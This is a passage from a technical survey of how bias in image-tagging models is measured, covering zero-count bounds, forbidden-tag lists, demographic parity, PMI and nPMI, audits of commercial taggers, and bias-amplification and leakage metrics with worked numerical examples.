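Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The bound is 0.3% for all 1,000 photographs, 0.5% for the 600 men and 0.75% for the 400 women, so a count of zero gives less assurance about the smaller group.

Ten thousand clean images bring the bound down to 3 in 10,000. At that rate, Google Photos, which had 500 million users in 2018, would have produced 150,000 offensive tags if each user had added one photograph of a person. To rule out a rate above one in a million, an auditor would need about three million clean images.

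The formula also holds only if the images are independent and resemble those the tagger will be used on. Twenty pictures each of 500 people make 10,000 images, but if the tagger's mistakes depend mainly on who is in the picture, the effective sample size is closer to 500 and the bound is closer to 0.6%. The portraits that Birhane and colleagues used show everyone in the same grey T-shirt under controlled lighting, so even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence of how a tagger performs on blurred party photographs.

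### Who writes the list, and what deletion achieves

A count covers only the tags and pairings on its list, and Katzman and colleagues think nobody could list every problematic one in advance. Azizi and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a list can miss. They retrained SteerViT to refuse requests such as "the criminal". The new version refused 99.8% of the sensitive words it was trained on, but only 62% of other sensitive words.

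Lists of insults also miss flattering stereotypes. In *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four models with positive words as well as negative ones. One model, ALIGN, was much more likely to apply "genius" to men than to women. Few people would put "genius" on a list of forbidden tags, so the problem shows up only when someone compares the two groups.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as offensive. For ImageNet, 12 students from four countries, all in one university department, decided. Yang and colleagues accept that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and planned to let visitors to the website report more categories. Luccioni and Crawford object that "safe" has no clear meaning until someone says for whom. Checking whether a word is offensive can also miss problems with the pictures filed under it. "Sleeper", one of the 158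 surviving categories, is an inoffensive word, but its pictures include candid shots of people asleep on trains who didn't know that anyone was photographing them.

The most serious weakness is that a developer can pass the test by deleting the tag. Once Google had blocked "gorilla", the count of that tag in Google Photos had to be zero, whatever the model had learned. Years later, Google found in internal testing that its Nest security camera was mistaking some Black people for animals, according to a former employee who spoke to The New York Times. Google fixed the problem before customers had access to the product. Removing tags connected with a social group can also erase that group from the descriptions.

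Removing words from the training data may not be enough either. SteerViT linked "criminal" and "thief" with Black people even though neither word occurs in the captions used to train its pointing. Such links are also present in training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million pictured people by perceived gender and race. They found that men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern were linked with crime-related content more strongly than expected.

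For the gravest errors, a plain count has an advantage over comparing groups. A tagger that labelled 1% of people in every group "gorilla" would treat all groups equally, but no company would release it. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications". She supported removing the label, "at least for a while", because people seldom need to label a gorilla and the harm from a mistake is large. Her reasoning seems right for "gorilla" but is much less persuasive for a tag such as "doctor", which people need often and which does little harm when occasionally wrong.

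## Comparing how often each group receives a tag

A tagger that uses no forbidden tags may still apply an ordinary one, such as "doctor", more readily to men. The simplest check is to compare how often each group receives the tag.

### Equal rates

A tagger satisfies demographic parity for a tag if it applies the tag to the same share of each group's images. The gap is

gap = P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₂),

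where P(y | x₁) is the share of images of group x₁ that receive tag y.

In the 1,000 photographs of medical staff, the tagger applies "doctor" to 160 of the 400 women (40%) and 400 of the 600 men (66.7%), a gap of 26.7 points. According to the hospital's records, 50% of the women and 66.7% of the men are doctors, so even a tagger that made no errors would have a gap of 16.7 points. The other 10 points arise because this tagger applies "doctor" to too few women.

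Calculating the gap requires group labels but no ground truth, so the auditor could have calculated it without the hospital's records. This saves a lot of work when a tagger has thousands of tags, because nobody has to check every photograph against every tag. However, right and wrong tags count the same. If all 160 women tagged "doctor" were nurses, the gap would still be 26.7 points. Closing the gap can also create errors. To match the men's rate, the tagger would have to apply "doctor" to 267 women, at least 67 of whom are not doctors.

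Some auditors divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. Here the ratio is 40/66.7, or 0.6. Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues note in *FairTest* (2015) that US law generally treats a ratio of four-fifths between two groups' hiring rates as discriminatory. No such convention exists for image tags.

The choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when a tag is rare. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed 1,505 photographs of faces to eight models that take in both images and text, and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. They counted how often each model gave an adverse answer, such as "suspect", and took the largest difference between any two groups. The average gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 6.2 for Llama-3.2-Vision. Khazaie and colleagues warn that when adverse answers are rare, even a small gap can mean that one group receives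 them several times as often as another. For example, rates of 0.1% and 0.5% differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but the second is five times the first.

### Association measures

Linguists have long measured which words tend to occur together, and one of their measures, pointwise mutual information (PMI), works for tags too. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

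PMI(x, y) = ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the share of all images that belong to group x and have tag y. In the example, 40% of the photographs show women, and 56% of all the photographs are tagged "doctor". If gender and the tag were unrelated, 0.40 × 0.56 = 22.4% of the photographs would show a woman tagged "doctor". The actual share is 16%, so the PMI for women is ln(16/22.4) = −0.34. For men, the expected share is 33.6% and the actual share is 40%, so the PMI is 0.17. The gap in PMI between men and women is 0.51.

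There is a shorter way to get this number. Since P(x, y)/P(x) is the same as P(y | x), the PMI equals ln P(y | x) − ln P(y). The second term is the same for both groups and cancels when we subtract:

PMI gap = ln P(y | x₁) − ln P(y | x₂) = ln(66.7/40) = 0.51

The PMI gap is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, while the parity gap is their difference.

PMI can reach higher values for rare tags than for common ones, which makes tags hard to compare. Normalized PMI (nPMI) divides PMI by −ln P(x, y), the highest value PMI could take for a pairing that rare. nPMI is −1 when a group and a tag never occur together, 0 when they occur together as often as chance would produce, and 1 when neither occurs without the other. In the example, nPMI is −0.34/1.83 = −0.18 for women and 0.17/0.92 = 0.19 for men, a gap of about 0.37.

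*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021), which applies these measures to image tags, omits the minus sign from the printed formula. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so anyone who used that formula would get every sign backwards and mistake tags linked with men for tags linked with women. The paper's lists of tags do show the associations in the correct direction.

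Other measures are based on the overlap between a group and a tag. The Jaccard index is the number of images that show group x and have tag y, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (demographic parity) | 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
| PMI | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| nPMI | −0.18 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Jaccard index | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

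The Jaccard index is a poor choice when the groups differ in size. If the tagger applied "doctor" to half of each group, the gap would be zero on the other three measures. The Jaccard index would still be 0.29 for women and 0.38 for men, only because the set contains more men.

Some studies instead measure what share of the images with a tag show women. In the example, women make up 160 of the 560 people tagged "doctor", or 29%. This share also depends on how many women and men are in the set. If there were 600 women and 400 men, tagged at the same rates, the share would be 47%.

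### Rare tags and common tags

Aka and colleagues wanted to find biased tags in vocabularies too large for anyone to check by hand. They used Open Images, a public collection of millions of photographs with nearly 20,000 tags. Software generated the tags, and people checked some of them. For each tag, the researchers calculated its association with the tag "man" and with the tag "woman", then ranked all the tags by the difference. They did this with ten measures of association.

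Aka and colleagues found that the overlap between rankings varied widely. PMI and squared PMI, a version that squares P(x, y), shared all of their top 100 tags, but squared PMI and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, a close relative of the Jaccard index, shared only seven.

Squaring P(x, y) doubles the PMI gap and adds a constant that depends only on how common the two groups are. Neither step changes the order of the tags, so the two measures always rank them identically, and an auditor gains no extra evidence by using both.

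The measures disagree mainly about how common the most biased tags are:

| Measure | Number of images with each of the top 100 tags | Some of the tags leaning most towards "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 6,104 to 785,045 | "Beauty", "happiness", "smile", "fashion" |
| PMI | 15 to 10,551 | "Dido flip" (a hairstyle), "treggings", "lace wig" |
| nPMI | 34 to 270,748 | "Dido flip", "eye liner", "lipstick", "long hair" |

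For example, suppose a tagger processes 10,000 pictures of women and 10,000 of men, and that it often applies the tag "smile" but very rarely applies "treggings" (a cross between trousers and leggings).

| Tag | Women tagged | Men tagged | Parity gap | PMI gap | nPMI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smile" | 6,000 | 3,000 | 30 points | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| "Treggings" | 20 | 1 | 0.19 points | 3.00 | 0.33 |

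The parity gap can't be larger than the higher of the two rates, so the gap for "treggings" could never exceed 0.2 percentage points, even if no man received the tag. The PMI gap depends only on the ratio of the rates, so "treggings", at 20 to 1, ranks above "smile", at 2 to 1. nPMI divides the two PMI values for "treggings" by 6.9 and 9.9, but those for "smile" by only 1.2 and 1.9. This brings the gaps for the two tags into a similar range, so both tags can appear near the top of the same list.

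A single image can also change the PMI gap for a rare tag substantially. If the tagger applied "treggings" to a second man, the gap would fall from 3.00 to 2.30, a change as large as the entire gap for "smile". According to Aka and colleagues, rare tags dominate the PMI ranking because the ratio can become very large when the smaller count falls to a single image.

Normalizing helps less when a count is zero. If no man received "treggings", the PMI gap would be infinite and the nPMI for men would drop to −1. A change in one photograph would then have raised the nPMI gap from 0.33 to 1.10, far above the gap for "smile". Anyone using these measures therefore needs a rule for very rare tags. For example, in part of their study of the LAION-400M image collection, Girrbach and colleagues left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times.

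Aka and colleagues recommend nPMI and released a tool for exploring it. They considered sorting tags into bands by frequency instead, but a company would then have to set an acceptable gap for each band. Their evidence for nPMI is that it finds both rare and common tags. That makes it good for deciding which tags to look at first, but they didn't test whether people would find the tags at the top of its list more harmful than those at the top of the other metrics' lists.

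### When the group is also a tag

In the study of Open Images, "man" and "woman" were themselves tags, made in the same way as "lipstick" and "smile". Nobody had to label the people separately, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But any errors in the group tags become part of the measured gap.

Suppose the tagger in the medical example also has to tag each person "man" or "woman", and wrongly tags 20 of the women "man". If these mistakes are random, they shrink the gap, as with other group labels, here from 26.7 points to 25.8. But if the tagger treats being a doctor as a sign that someone is a man, all 20 may come from the women it tagged "doctor". Then 140 of the 380 people tagged "woman" (36.8%) and 420 of the 620 people tagged "man" (67.7%) are also tagged "doctor". The gap grows to 30.9 points, even though the "doctor" tags haven't changed.

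The inflated number correctly describes how strongly the tagger links the *words* "man" and "doctor", which may be what a developer wants to know. But it's a worse guide to how the tagger treats men and women.

A tag also belongs to a whole image, so in a photograph of a couple, "lipstick" occurs with both "man" and "woman", whoever is wearing it. Girrbach and colleagues reduced this problem by labelling each person separately. They discarded images of mixed groups when they studied crime-related captions. They also found that 17% of the images with people showed both men and women.

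They collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset. Men appeared 57% more often than expected, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, so appearing 206% more often, or about three times as often as expected, corresponds to a PMI of about 1.1.

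These figures depend on software whose labels only partly match people's judgments. On a sample of 648 images, the race classifier's agreement with two human annotators averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.65, and disagreement was high over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Random misclassification tends to shrink differences between groups, so it is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Errors that depend on the scene are more troubling. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden, so it might classify a masked robber as a man even with no face visible.

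### What audits of taggers have found

Tramèr and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind with their tool, FairTest. They applied a ready-made tagger with 200 tags to 1,405 photographs of Black people and 1,243 of white people from ImageNet, and kept five tags for each image. Because they didn't know which tags to suspect, they used a regression to find the 35 tags that best predicted each race. They then compared how often each group received those tags in photographs they had held back.

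| Tag | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| "Helmet" | 8% | 3% |
| "Drum" | 4% | 0% |
| "Cattle" | 2% | 0% |
| "Person" | 96% | 99% |
| "Lipstick" | 1% | 4% |
| "Face powder" | 1% | 10% |

Holding photographs back guards against false alarms. If someone tests 200 tags at the usual 5% level of significance, about ten will seem to differ between the groups even if none really does. With the 20,000 tags in Open Images, about 1,000 would. Tramèr and colleagues also corrected their results for the number of comparisons.

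The table doesn't show which differences are errors. Some of the photographs may well have contained drums. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the images tagged "cattle" and found no farm animals in them. The gap in "person" also reflects errors, since every photograph showed a person. Identifying the errors in both cases required knowing what was in the pictures, which wasn't needed to compare how often each group received a tag.

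In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) removed many of the real differences by choosing unusually similar pictures. They gave Google's tagger the official portraits of members of the US Congress from 2017 to 2019. The people pictured all have the same job, wear business clothes and look at the camera. The researchers sorted the tags into types and adjusted for each politician's party, race and age.

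| Type of tag | Average number per woman | Average number per man |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traits and body | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The tag "hairstyle" went to more than half of the women and almost none of the men, although by the researchers' count women were only about 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. "Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google applied more often to women than to men. Men were more likely to get "spokesperson", "military officer" and "white collar worker". The researchers found no substantial differences by race or party.

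Schwemmer and colleagues found similar patterns in two other commercial taggers. Amazon's tagger applied "attorney" and "executive" to men and "girl", "teen" and "kid" to women, though nobody in the portraits was under 34. Microsoft's applied "kitchen" and "cake" to some portraits of women that contained neither.

Smiles were harder to assess. Google applied "smile" to more than 90% of the women and less than 25% of the men, while one of the researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. Schwemmer and colleagues recommend avoiding the tag because people disagree about what counts as a smile. If many of the men had only a slight smile, part of the gap in Google's tags may come from differences in expression.

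Google's person detector also did worse on women, recognizing 75.5% of the women in the portraits as women and 85.8% of the men as men. An audit that relied on Google's gender labels would have left out about a quarter of the congresswomen. Google later stopped labelling people by gender in this service.

The same pattern appears in later systems. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP the portraits and all the tags that the three commercial services had returned. CLIP applied words about hair and appearance more often to women, and words such as "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, the tags applied more often to men changed to words about appearance, such as "suit" and "tie".

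*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) reports that tags about looks still went mostly to women and tags about education mostly to men. One of the taggers it tested, from Clarifai, applied "sexy" only to people the software had classified as female. Some images received both "man" and "woman", which complicates any method that uses those tags to define the groups.

Free-form descriptions are harder to compare. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) submitted 48,200 images to Google's search-by-image feature and got 17,944 different descriptions, so each occurred fewer than three times on average. The language of the descriptions also varied with the person in the picture. For example, 6% of the descriptions of people classified as Indian were in Hindi. With so many rare descriptions, the ratio for any single one would be close to meaningless, so researchers have to group them by language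 or subject before comparing rates.

### Whether correct tags can be unfair

Many of the tags in the Congress study were accurate. Crowd workers mostly agreed with Google's tags on a separate set of 9,250 images that the politicians had posted on Twitter. It isn't obvious what is wrong with tagging a congresswoman as having brown hair if she does have brown hair.

Katzman and colleagues argue that the harm comes from the pattern of tags. Tagging men with their professions and women with their looks suggests that these are what matter about each group, even if every tag is correct. This argument is strong for taggers because they return only some of the words that are true of an image. Thousands would be true of a portrait, and Google's tagger typically returned only a handful. Both the men and the women had hair and jobs, so nothing in the pictures required different kinds of tags for each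 group.

Selective tags can also mislead people who use them as data. From the tags on the Twitter images, women in Congress seemed to post more about fashion and appearance, and men more about business and the military. Schwemmer and colleagues concluded that they couldn't trust such differences as evidence of what politicians post, because the tagger produced tags about women's looks even for official portraits.

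Some gaps in tagging reflect real differences between the pictures. None of the congressmen had long hair, and none of the congresswomen wore a necktie. A tagger could apply these tags equally only by using them wrongly or not using them at all. Katzman and colleagues add that forcing equal tags on different groups can erase something important about their lives.

Schwemmer and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, conditional demographic parity, under which people in comparable pictures should receive a tag at the same rate. If men and women wear suits equally often, they should get the tag "suit" equally often. This standard requires some knowledge of what the pictures contain, so it loses part of parity's appeal. In the medical example, the obvious comparison, between women and men who really are doctors, requires the hospital's records and turns the test into a comparison of error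 rates.

A difference between groups can disappear after conditioning on another variable. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In the half of the data they used for testing, the university admitted 32% of the women who applied and 48% of the men. When they compared applicants to the same department, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and the only department with a significant gap favoured women.

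But a feature can explain a gap without making it fair, so someone has to decide which explanations to accept. Suppose the medical tagger applies "doctor" at equal rates to men and women in white coats, and rarely to anyone without one. If fewer of the female doctors wear white coats in their photographs, conditioning on the coat would make the gap disappear, even though the tagger would still miss more of the female doctors.

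Unequal tagging therefore seems good evidence of unfairness when the pictures are alike and the tagger chooses among many true words, as with the Congress portraits. It is much weaker evidence when the question is factual, such as whether someone is a doctor, and the groups in the pictures really differ. Researchers don't always make this distinction. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) criticizes automated audits of image generators for treating demographic parity as fairness without a well-justified target.

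Equal rates don't guarantee good treatment either. Khazaie and colleagues asked eight models questions that nobody could answer from a face, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, and allowed "cannot tell" as an answer. Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest gap between groups, at 0.7 points, but it guessed 99% of the time, regardless of who was in the picture.

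## Measuring whether a model strengthens patterns in its training data

When a tagger applies a tag to one group more often than to another, the difference may come from the photographs, the tagger or both. In the medical example, 16.7 points of the 26.7-point gap reflect the hospital's records. Measures of bias amplification try to isolate the rest by comparing a model's output with its training data and counting only how much the model has strengthened a link between group and tag.

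The 2024 survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* notes that such a measure doesn't require a prior idea of what equal treatment would look like. Unequal tagging rates count against a model only if they differ from the rates in its training data.

### The cooking result

Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced the first measure of this kind in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) and tried it on two collections of photographs, imSitu and COCO. Each imSitu photograph is labeled with an activity and who is doing it. The researchers kept about 60,000 images of 212 human activities. COCO labels objects but not gender, so they took gender from the captions and dropped images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. They kept 66 objects. The models had to predict the person's gender as well as the activity or objects.

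For each tag, the researchers calculated the share of its images that show a given group:

b(tag, group) = (images with the tag that show the group) / (images with the tag that show any group)

With two groups, a tag leans towards the one whose share is above 1/2. The amplification for that tag is the group's share in the model's predictions minus its share in the training data. The overall score is the average amplification across all tags.

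In imSitu's training data, 33% of the people cooking were men. In the photographs that the trained model labelled "cooking", it labelled 16% of the people as men. Women's share therefore rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 0.17. For "serving", men's share fell from 40% to 12%.

Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification on test photographs averaged 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO. On an earlier set of held-out photographs, fewer than half of imSitu's activities showed any amplification. Amplification was larger for tags that already leaned heavily towards one gender.

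### Ovens, keyboards and a threshold

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the COCO predictions and raised three objections to the 2017 measure.

The score ignores every group that a tag leans away from, which is a problem when there are more than two groups. Suppose a tag belongs on 40 of 50 images of group A, 10 of 50 images of group B and 20 of 30 images of group C. Group A has 40 of the 70 correct tags and is the only group with more than a third, so the score counts only group A. Now suppose a model tags group A correctly, never tags group B and tags every image of group C. Group A still has 40 of 70 tags, so the score is zero, even though group B's rate has fallen from 20% to zero and group C's has risen from 67% to 100%.

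The 2017 measure also does not account for group size. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the measure treats "oven" as a male tag, even though men are less common in those images than in COCO as a whole. The model cut the men's share by 10 points, which strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the measure gave this a score of −0.10, which indicates a reduction in bias.

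Finally, the measure doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Among images tagged "keyboard", the men's share rose from 70% to 83%. The model could have tagged nonexistent keyboards in images of men, or labelled women at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the true labels. The model found keyboards in only 0.20% of the images of men, although 0.32% contained one. But it labelled the person a man in 78% of the images that contained a keyboard, when the true figure was 70%, so the error was mainly in the gender predictions.

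The same was true of the COCO result as a whole. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, but 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold for "man" on a separate set of images until the predicted share matched the real one. This reduced average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. A more elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues, which adjusts predictions jointly so that each tag's gender ratio stays close to its ratio in training, had reduced it only to 0.021.

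Most of the COCO figure therefore came from the model applying the label "man" too often overall, which changing one threshold could correct. The gender ratios for individual objects may still have been wrong after that change, because increases for some objects can cancel decreases for others in an average. The reanalysis didn't cover imSitu, so it doesn't affect that result.

### Separating the two directions

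Wang and Russakovsky replaced the single score with two. One measures how a person's group influences the tag, and the other how the tag influences the group that the model predicts. For each pair of a group and a tag, they calculate a change:

- Group to tag: P(model applies tag | group) − P(image deserves tag | group)
- Tag to group: P(model predicts group | image deserves tag) − P(group | image deserves tag)

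If the group and the tag occur together more often than chance would produce, an increase strengthens the pattern and counts as positive. If they occur together less often than chance would produce, a decrease strengthens the pattern, so the metric reverses the sign of the change. The score is the average over all pairs of group and tag.

Suppose the training data for the medical tagger had the same proportions as the hospital's records. Men were then 400 of the 600 doctors, or 66.7%, and are 400 of the 560 people tagged "doctor", or 71.4%. The 2017 measure is the difference, 0.048. The group-to-tag measure takes a few more steps:

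| Step | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are doctors | 50% | 66.7% |
| Share tagged "doctor" | 40% | 66.7% |
| Change | −0.10 | 0 |
| Share of all photographs expected by chance to show a doctor of this group | 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% | 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% |
| Actual share | 20%, so reverse the sign | 40%, so keep the sign |
| Contribution | 0.10 | 0 |

The average of 0.10 and 0 is 0.05. With two groups and a tag that is more common in one of them, the result is always half the increase in the parity gap, which here rose from 16.7 to 26.7 points.

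The two measures nearly agree here because the tagger doesn't yet predict gender. Suppose it now does, and it mistakes 20 of the female doctors it tagged "doctor" for men. It then labels 420 of the 600 real doctors as men, or 70% instead of 66.7%, so the tag-to-group score is 0.033. The group-to-tag score is still 0.05 because it uses people's real groups. The 2017 measure rises to 0.083 because men now appear to be 420 of the 560 people tagged "doctor", but that number doesn't show that there are two separate problems.

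*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners, measures amplification as the full growth in the gap and breaks that growth down into errors. In the medical example, the tagger misses 50 female doctors and wrongly tags 10 other women, a net loss of 40 tags, or 10% of the women. It also misses 40 male doctors but wrongly tags 40 other men, so the men's rate doesn't change. Amplification thus depends on whether the two kinds of error balance within each group, and a group can have many errors without affecting the score.

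To see whether the two directions really come apart, Wang and Russakovsky trained models on COCO images in which they progressively hid the people. They trained five models for each condition and gave 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | People visible | People partly masked | People fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| Group to tag | 0.001 ± 0.002 | −0.004 ± 0.001 | −0.005 ± 0.002 |
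| Tag to group | 0.027 ± 0.013 | 0.043 ± 0.009 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |

Hiding people removed visual cues to gender, so gender had less influence on which objects the models found. But the models still had to predict gender, and they relied more on the objects to do it. The 2017 measure rose, which would suggest that masking had made matters worse. The intervals for partial and full masking overlap in every row, so the experiment gives stronger evidence of a difference between visible and fully hidden people than of a steady trend as more of each person is hidden.

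A tagger that doesn't predict gender has no tag-to-group amplification, which was the larger of the two effects in this experiment. This is one consequence of Google's decision to stop labelling people by gender.

### Why models amplify

If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a cook is a man or a woman, a model has to guess. If 67% of the cooks in its training data were women, it will be right most often by guessing "woman" every time, which makes women 100% of the cooks in its guesses.

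In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this for a simplified kind of data. They defined amplification as how much more often a model predicts a class than the class occurs. When the features distinguish the classes poorly, even the best possible classifier over-predicts the more common class, and correcting this would make it less accurate. If three-quarters of examples belong to one class and the features are weak enough, this classifier predicts that class almost every time.

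Some amplification can be avoided. Leino and colleagues also found that standard training relies too heavily on weak clues when data are scarce. If more of these clues point towards one class, the model predicts that class too often, even when the classes are equally common. Removing such clues reduced amplification without harming accuracy. In a model that labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive", doing so eliminated 95% of the bias.

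In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) examined the causes of bias amplification in a controlled setting. They used ordinary and colour-inverted images as the two groups, and varied how strongly inversion correlated with the class a model had to predict. Models amplified the correlation when it was of intermediate strength, but not when there was none. Amplification was high in the smallest models, fell as model size increased, and rose again in the largest. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on whatever is easy to recognize, while large ones have enough capacity to use the group as an additional clue.

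Bias amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class. If that holds for real photographs, taggers are most likely to amplify bias in tags such as "doctor", where the person's apparent gender is often obvious and the profession isn't. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment marked groups by inverting images, which changes the whole image, and gender is a much subtler cue.

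### Several tags at once

In imSitu, men appear more often than women in pictures of unloading and also in pictures taken indoors. But women are in the majority in pictures of unloading *indoors*, because the women are unloading laundry or dishes and the men are mostly outside with packages. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, therefore extended both earlier measures to every combination of tags that occurs in the data. (Dora Zhao, who led this study, is not the Zhao who led the 2017 one.)

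One experiment showed what single tags can miss by adding white pixels to three corners of handwritten-digit images. Each pixel on its own was equally common in the two groups, but images with one particular pair of pixels belonged to the first group 80% of the time. The model's predictions raised that to 92%. The single-tag measures gave zero, while the extended version of the 2017 measure gave 0.092.

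Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also took the absolute value of every change, so that increases and decreases wouldn't cancel out. In another run with the digits, changes of +0.61 and −0.60 had averaged close to zero. For a COCO model trained on data balanced for single objects, the 2017 measure was −0.019, which looks like a slight reduction in bias. Using absolute values raised it to 0.055, and including combinations raised it to 0.219.

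Attempts to reduce bias can also look more successful than they are when judged on single tags. One method that resamples the training data brought the 2017 measure on COCO from −0.006 to 0.003, but raised the extended measure from 0.145 to 0.172.

Because the metric uses absolute values, a model that weakened every stereotype by ten points would score the same as one that strengthened them all by ten points. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang accept this and recommend publishing the signed figures too. They also argue that weakening a pattern isn't always desirable. Women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that under-predicted women typing could erase them from the activity.

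Absolute values also make random noise look like amplification, because chance errors no longer cancel out. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) point out in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* that this problem is worst for rare combinations. They add that the measure fails when the test images differ from the training images. In one of their tests, colours went with particular digits in 99% of the training images but not in the test images. An ordinary model classified 25.5% of the test digits correctly and a corrected model 74.6%. Yet the multi-attribute measure was almost twice as high for the corrected model, because it ignored the misleading colours and so departed further from the patterns in the training data.

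Dwivedi and colleagues instead compare predictions with the true labels of the test images, which solves that problem and ranks the corrected model as better. Their way of handling rare combinations is less convincing. They divide each change by the square root of the number of images, so a combination with 4 images gets five times the weight of one with 100. Estimates from 4 images are already about five times as noisy, so their chance errors would contribute roughly 25 times as much to the score.

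### Balanced data and leakage

If men and women appear equally often with every tag in the training data, the earlier single-tag measures find no link between gender and tags for a model to amplify. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) showed that balancing the data this way doesn't prevent amplification. They measured leakage, which is how well a second model, called an attacker, can guess a person's gender from the tags alone.

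The researchers add random errors to the true tags until those tags are only as accurate as the model's, then train an attacker to guess gender from them. They train a second attacker on the model's output. Amplification is the second attacker's accuracy minus the first's. The random errors matter because any mistakes in the tags make gender harder to guess, so without them an inaccurate model would look less biased than it is.

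In the medical example, an attacker guessing the gender of equal numbers of men and women does best by guessing "man" for anyone tagged "doctor" and "woman" for everyone else. The tagger is 86% accurate, so we flip a random 14% of the true labels to match. This leaves 62% of men and 50% of women labelled as doctors, and the attacker is right (62 + 50)/2 = 56% of the time. With the tagger's tags, the attacker is right for 66.7% of men and 60% of women, an average of 63.3%, so amplification is 63.3 − 56 = 7.3 points.

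Wang and colleagues obtained these results for models that predicted objects or activities but not gender:

| Training data | Attacker's accuracy, true tags with random errors | Attacker's accuracy, model's output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

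Balancing brought the accuracy of guessing gender from the true tags close to the 50% expected by chance, but hardly changed the amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a dataset can only be balanced on features that have been labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and many of the cooking pictures also contain children, who aren't labelled. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often across the whole dataset, the model will then apply "cooking" to women too often.

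The size of these figures calls for some caution because the attackers for the models used the raw scores for every tag, while those for the data had only yes-or-no labels. A score just below the threshold and one close to zero both mean "no tag", but they may carry different information about gender. Some of the 10 points may therefore reflect information that someone who receives only the tags would not have.

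The 2017 correction brought the gender ratios closer to those in the data, but the tags still revealed just as much about gender. For COCO models that predicted gender, amplification measured by leakage was 12.9 points without the correction and 13.2 with it. Training the model to hide gender from an attacker reduced it to 4.8.

Researchers still use the method. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) prefers it to gaps in accuracy or false positive rates because the method detects when a model relies on features that stand in for gender. The paper averages five runs because the random errors make each result vary. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) adapts amplification measures to captions, and *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) adapts them to image generators.

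### Adding direction to leakage

Leakage can't show whether gender influenced the tags or the tags influenced the predicted gender. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combined it with the idea of direction. For group-to-tag amplification, one attacker predicts the true tags from a person's group, and another predicts the model's tags from the same information. If D and M are the two attackers' performance, with the true tags again adjusted for accuracy, then

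DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

Directional predictability amplification (DPA) ranges from −1 to 1. The same increase in bias gives a higher score when the training data were less biased. A rise from 0 to 0.05 gives a score of 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.03.

Tokas and colleagues repeated the masking experiment on COCO images balanced for 12 objects. As they hid more of each person, the tag-to-group DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the 2017 and directional measures stayed at zero. A separate analysis of which pixels influenced the predictions confirmed that the model relied more on the background, including skis and ski poles, which were not among the labelled objects.

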